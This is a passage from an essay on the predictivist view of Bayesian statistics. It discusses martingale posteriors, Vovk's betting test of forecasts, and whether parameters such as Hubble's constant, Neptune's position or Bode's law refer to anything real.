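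Suppose someone gives heads on a third toss a probability of 0.4 after no heads in the first two, 0.5 after one and 0.6 after two. The formula then gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 for zero, one, two and three heads. The three conditional probabilities therefore determine the price of every bet on the three tosses. Any other three numbers strictly between 0 and 1 would also be coherent. Someone could even say 0.6 after no heads and 0.4 after two, although no prior over a coin's bias makes heads less probable after more heads.

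Lad and Sanfilippo's main example is a beekeeper with thousands of hives, who wants to predict how many contain a cell for raising a new queen. The beekeeper inspects 100. If between 25 and 60 of them have such a cell, the beekeeper will use the observed fraction as the probability that the next hive has one. If the count falls outside that range, the beekeeper will adjust the fraction towards it, and will never give a probability below 0.10 or above 0.70. A person who knows bees might hold these opinions, and none of them involves a parameter. They limit the probabilities for the whole apiary but do not determine a single distribution.

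The beekeeper cannot use the observed fraction as the probability for the next hive at every sample size, because that rule looks modest but implies an extreme opinion. It is Johnson's rule with $k=0$, a Pólya urn that starts empty. After one hive with a queen cell, the fraction is 1, so the beekeeper would be certain that the second hive and every later one had a queen cell too.

### Simulating the missing data

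Scientists often want to estimate a quantity such as a population average as well as predict the next observation. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that predictions are enough for this too. On their account, a person is uncertain about the average only because some of the data are missing, since anyone who had seen the whole population could calculate it.

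Their method turns this into a procedure, which works as follows for a coin that has shown six heads in ten tosses.

1. Choose a rule for predicting the next toss from the tosses so far. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 7/12.
2. Simulate the next toss with that probability, add the result to the record, and apply the rule again. Continue until the record contains, say, ten thousand tosses.
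3. Calculate the quantity of interest from the completed record. Here it is the proportion of heads.
4. Go back to the ten real tosses and repeat the simulation many times.

The proportions from the repeated simulations form a distribution, which Fong and colleagues call the *martingale posterior*. With Laplace's rule, it approaches the ordinary posterior for the coin's bias, a Beta(7, 5) distribution, as the simulated records get longer. Joseph Doob proved the general result behind this in 1949. If the rule is derived from a prior and a model, simulating the future and calculating the parameter gives the same distribution as Bayes' theorem. If the population is finite, one can stop the simulation at the population's actual size, and the parameter is then an ordinary observable.

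Fong and colleagues checked this on ten measurements from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, using a standard normal prior for its mean. The exact posterior had a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. They repeatedly extended the data with a thousand simulated measurements, and the distribution of the resulting averages was very close to the exact posterior. In theory, a thousand extra measurements recover about 99 per cent of the posterior's variance. This confirms that the simulation works, but the predictions were derived from an ordinary prior, so it does not show that a prior is unnecessary.

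The method is new when the rule does not come from a prior. The simplest such rule predicts that the next observation will repeat one of those already seen, each with equal probability. This is a Pólya urn whose first balls are the data, and it reproduces Donald Rubin's 1981 *Bayesian bootstrap*. It gives no probability to values that have not yet appeared, so someone who used it after measuring ten people's heights would rule out every other height. Fong and colleagues developed smoother rules to avoid this.

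Under some prediction rules, the simulated results might never settle down. Fong and colleagues therefore require that, given the data so far, every future observation has the same distribution, whether it comes next or a thousand steps later. Equivalently, a person must not expect their prediction to drift. In the earlier example, someone gave heads a probability of 0.60, which would become 0.70 after a head and 0.45 after a tail. Weighted by their probabilities, the two later figures average $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.45=0.60$, as the condition requires. A sequence of predictions with this property is a *martingale*, and a theorem of Doob's guarantees that it converges.

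Every exchangeable sequence meets this condition, but so do others, some of which imply strange opinions. Suppose a forecaster moves their probability of heads a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Starting from 0.5, it becomes 0.55 or 0.45, so on average it stays at 0.5. But the steps shrink only if the probability approaches 0 or 1. The rule therefore implies that the coin will end up landing almost always heads or almost always tails, so the martingale posterior for the long-run proportion puts all its weight on 0 and 1. Few people who use such a smoothing rule would endorse that.

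Fong and colleagues consider choosing a prediction rule no more subjective than choosing a model for the data. That seems fair, but the smoothing rule shows that the difficulty of choosing a prior carries over to choosing a prediction rule. A person still has to check what the rule implies about the long run, which is easiest to describe with a parameter.

Later work extends the idea to prediction methods that were not designed to be Bayesian. Fortini and Petrone show that some algorithms that update their predictions one observation at a time correspond to learning rules that become exchangeable only in the limit. These algorithms include a common method for fitting models by small successive corrections. The correspondence lets users attach probabilities to results that would otherwise be single numbers. Fortini and Petrone claim only that prediction comes first in the foundations, and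 they admit that building a model entirely from predictions can be hard and that parameters may be meaningful even when they are unobservable.

### Forecasts without a prior

A prior constrains how a person's forecasts change over time, because Bayes' theorem determines each one from the last. Vovk proves that when the person also learns things that no model includes, coherence places no restriction on how one forecast relates to the next. For example, a weather forecaster might give a probability on Monday that it will rain on Friday, and a different one on Tuesday after receiving reports from weather stations all over the world. Any change could be the right response to something the forecaster has learned.

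His alternative is to test forecasts by betting against them. An opponent, whom Vovk calls Sceptic, starts with one dollar, trades tickets at the forecaster's current prices, and may never go into debt. If Sceptic becomes rich, the forecasts have done badly. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Friday a probability of 0.2 on Monday, 0.8 on Tuesday, 0.2 on Wednesday and 0.8 on Thursday. Sceptic buys five one-dollar tickets on Monday and sells them on Tuesday for four dollars, then buys twenty on Wednesday and sells them on Thursday for sixteen. No single change of mind was incoherent, and Friday's weather is still unknown. But a forecaster whose probabilities followed the evidence would have given Sceptic's strategy at most a 1 in 16 chance of turning one dollar into sixteen.

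The test uses nothing except forecasts, prices and events. For a predictivist, this is all that a probability has to answer to.

### One constant, several experiments

Gelman and the statistician Christian Robert describe parameters as typically "fixed but unknown", and say that Bayesians put probabilities on their knowledge of them. One of their examples is Hubble's constant, which relates the speed of distant galaxies to their distance. Deborah Mayo quotes the passage in *Does statistics have an ontology?*, a post on her blog Error Statistics, and complains that a modeller's uncertainty about a parameter is one of the least clear ideas in Bayesian statistics. But the example also suggests a reason to think the parameter is more than an aid to prediction. Astronomers estimate the constant from exploding stars and from faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe. In the early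 2020s, the first method gave about 73 (in kilometres per second per megaparsec) and the second about 67. Many physicists regarded this as a serious problem, which makes sense if both methods estimate the same quantity. If they were just separate rules for predicting the stars and the radiation, both could work well without conflicting.

A predictivist can answer by considering a larger set of observables. Someone who believes in a single constant has connected opinions about the two kinds of data, so a surprising result from the stars changes what they expect from the radiation. The constant summarises this connection, just as a mint's setting summarises the connection between its coins.

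The predictivist correctly describes what the physicist will bet on, but explains less convincingly why. A person can reach a prior over a coin's bias by judging that the order of the tosses does not matter, and a hyperprior by judging that the coins are interchangeable. But a theory of how the universe expands, rather than a judgement of symmetry, connects the brightness of a star with the temperature of the sky, and physicists state that theory in terms of the constant. The predictivist can remove the constant from the final opinion, but would have had great difficulty forming that opinion without it.

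### Parameters that become observable

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus. The planet's position was a parameter he fitted to observations of Uranus. Johann Galle then searched that part of the sky with a telescope and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position.

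This case is not much of a problem for the predictivist, because people could have bet on the planet's position before the discovery and settled the bet afterwards. The position was therefore an observable all along, like the contents of an urn that somebody later opens. Savage had allowed for such parameters. Still, what Le Verrier believed about the planet did not change when Galle found it. Whether a quantity counts as observable depends partly on the telescopes available, and that seems a poor reason to deny that people literally had opinions about it before they could observe it.

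The discovery of Neptune doesn't show that every parameter refers to something real, though. Le Verrier's equations described a body that astronomers could look for, but nobody expects a better instrument to detect the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that describe a mint.

### Changing one thing at a time

The river with the salmon counter raises a different problem, because its counts cannot distinguish a hundred fish an hour from two hundred with half the detection probability. Two people who hold these two opinions would make different predictions if the owners installed a counter that detects every fish, even though they seem to agree if observables are all that matter. The first would expect the new counter to record about a hundred fish an hour, and the second about two hundred. Replacing the counter changes the detection probability but not the number of fish, and a single parameter for the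 average count could not express that.

The predictivist again answers by widening the class of observables, this time to include the counts that the new counter would produce. The two people agreed only about the old counter, so they never agreed about everything observable.

One could measure such opinions by offering a bet on the new counter's results that is called off if nobody installs it. This works only if the decision to install it is not itself evidence about the number of fish. Suppose a person thinks 100 and 200 fish an hour equally probable, and thinks the owners would buy the new counter with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, because they have more money when fish are plentiful. If the owners install it, the person should expect $0.2\times100+0.8\times200=180$ fish an hour, which is a sensible price for the bet. But the person would expect the counter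 to show 150 if somebody installed it regardless of how much money the owners had. The bet gives 150 if the owners decide by coin toss.

So careful bets can capture opinions about interventions, at least where people could carry them out, but the list of observables has to be very long. The owners could also clean the old counter, move it upstream, close a dam or restock the river, alone or in any combination. People work out their opinions about these actions from a belief about which parameters each would change, rather than holding a separate opinion about every one. If the list of observables has to include everything that parameters help people to predict, the claim that parameters are only aids to prediction becomes hard to refute, but it also becomes a weaker objection to them.

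### The probability of a theory

Marschak noted that de Finetti's 1971 paper on the probability of a theory and the probabilities of facts made extensive use of an example from Good. The example was Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun. The formula adds 0.4 to each number in the sequence 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, which doubles after 0.3. With the earth's distance as the unit, the results are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2 and 10.0. The planets known at the time were at 0.39, 0.72, 1.00, 1.52, 5.20 and 9.5, with nothing at 2.8.

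In 1969 Good tried to put a number on his confidence that this regularity had a scientific basis and was not due to chance. His paper caused a bitter discussion. In 1974 de Finetti defended him, calling it "incredibly strange" that people attack an honest attempt to state a degree of confidence when they readily accept an eminent scientist's unexplained preference for one theory over another.

De Finetti's defence is surprising, since he held that only verifiable events have probabilities, and no observation obviously verifies that a regularity has a scientific basis. But the probability someone gives the law does affect how they should bet on planets. Suppose that in 1780 someone gave a probability of 1/100 to a strict version of the law, on which every new planet would lie within 5 per cent of the predicted distance. If the law was false, they thought, the next planet could be anywhere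 from 1.2 to 4 times as far out as Saturn, with equal ratios equally probable. The law predicted 19.6, and the probability of a planet lying within 5 per cent of that by chance was about 0.083. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, at 19.2, which raised the law's probability to about 11 per cent. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, at 2.77. If chance could have put it anywhere in the gap, on the same scale of ratios, the law's probability rose to about 60 per cent. The person should then have been willing to pay up to 63 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the next planet lay within 5 per cent of 38.8. The ticket would have lost, because the next planet was Neptune, at 30.1.

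That refutes the strict version, which the predictivist can translate completely because it is only a list of distances. Good was asking about a looser version, in which some physical process might space planets out in roughly this way, with Neptune as an exception. Pluto, discovered in 1930, is at 39.5, near where the strict version puts Neptune. A person who believes in such a process will expect similar patterns around other stars. Nobody could have settled a bet on that in 1969, but astronomers have since found thousands of planets there.

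The wider class of observables therefore covers this case too, and better than the predictivist's critics might expect. But nobody could have listed everything in that class in 1969. A theory about how planets form has consequences for meteorites, the ages of rocks and the readings of instruments that do not exist yet, and a person who believes the theory learns only gradually which facts it bears on. This counts against translating the theory into a fixed list of bets, but it does not show that the theory has any content beyond all the observations it could ever bear on.

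### Two readings of a hyperprior

For a predictivist, a hyperprior is a rule for learning about one group from others. The rule can be good or bad, but there is no further fact that it gets right or wrong. On this view, two statisticians have the same opinion if they make the same predictions about all possible patients, even if they split the variance of the clinics' overall average between levels differently. The predictivist would choose between hyperpriors for the eight schools by comparing what they predict about a ninth school.

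Predictive simulation does not yet remove the hidden quantities from such problems. Fong and colleagues briefly consider a hierarchical model and suggest simulating the unknown parameters of the observed groups, then those of endless further groups, and calculating the quantity of interest from all of them. This treats the parameters as missing observations, although nobody could have observed a coin's bias. A strict predictivist would instead have to simulate endless tosses of endless coins, using a rule for predicting a new coin's tosses from those of earlier coins. In the ordinary model, that rule comes from the hyperprior.

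Someone who believes that parameters are real can say more about some hyperpriors, but not all. If each coin has a real bias, and the mint has struck ten thousand coins, then the average and spread of those ten thousand biases are real numbers, and an opinion about them can be right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out. But $a$ and $b$ describe an infinite population from which the ten thousand coins are supposed to be a sample, and the mint never struck the rest. Believing that $a$ has a true value requires believing that the minting process has a fixed tendency to produce coins of various kinds. A worn die or a badly mixed alloy might be evidence of such a tendency, and an engineer could change either one and see whether later coins behave differently. For the eight schools, it is much less clear what process $\tau$ would describe. A person can believe that coaching has a real effect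 in each school without believing that anything fixed how much those effects would differ.
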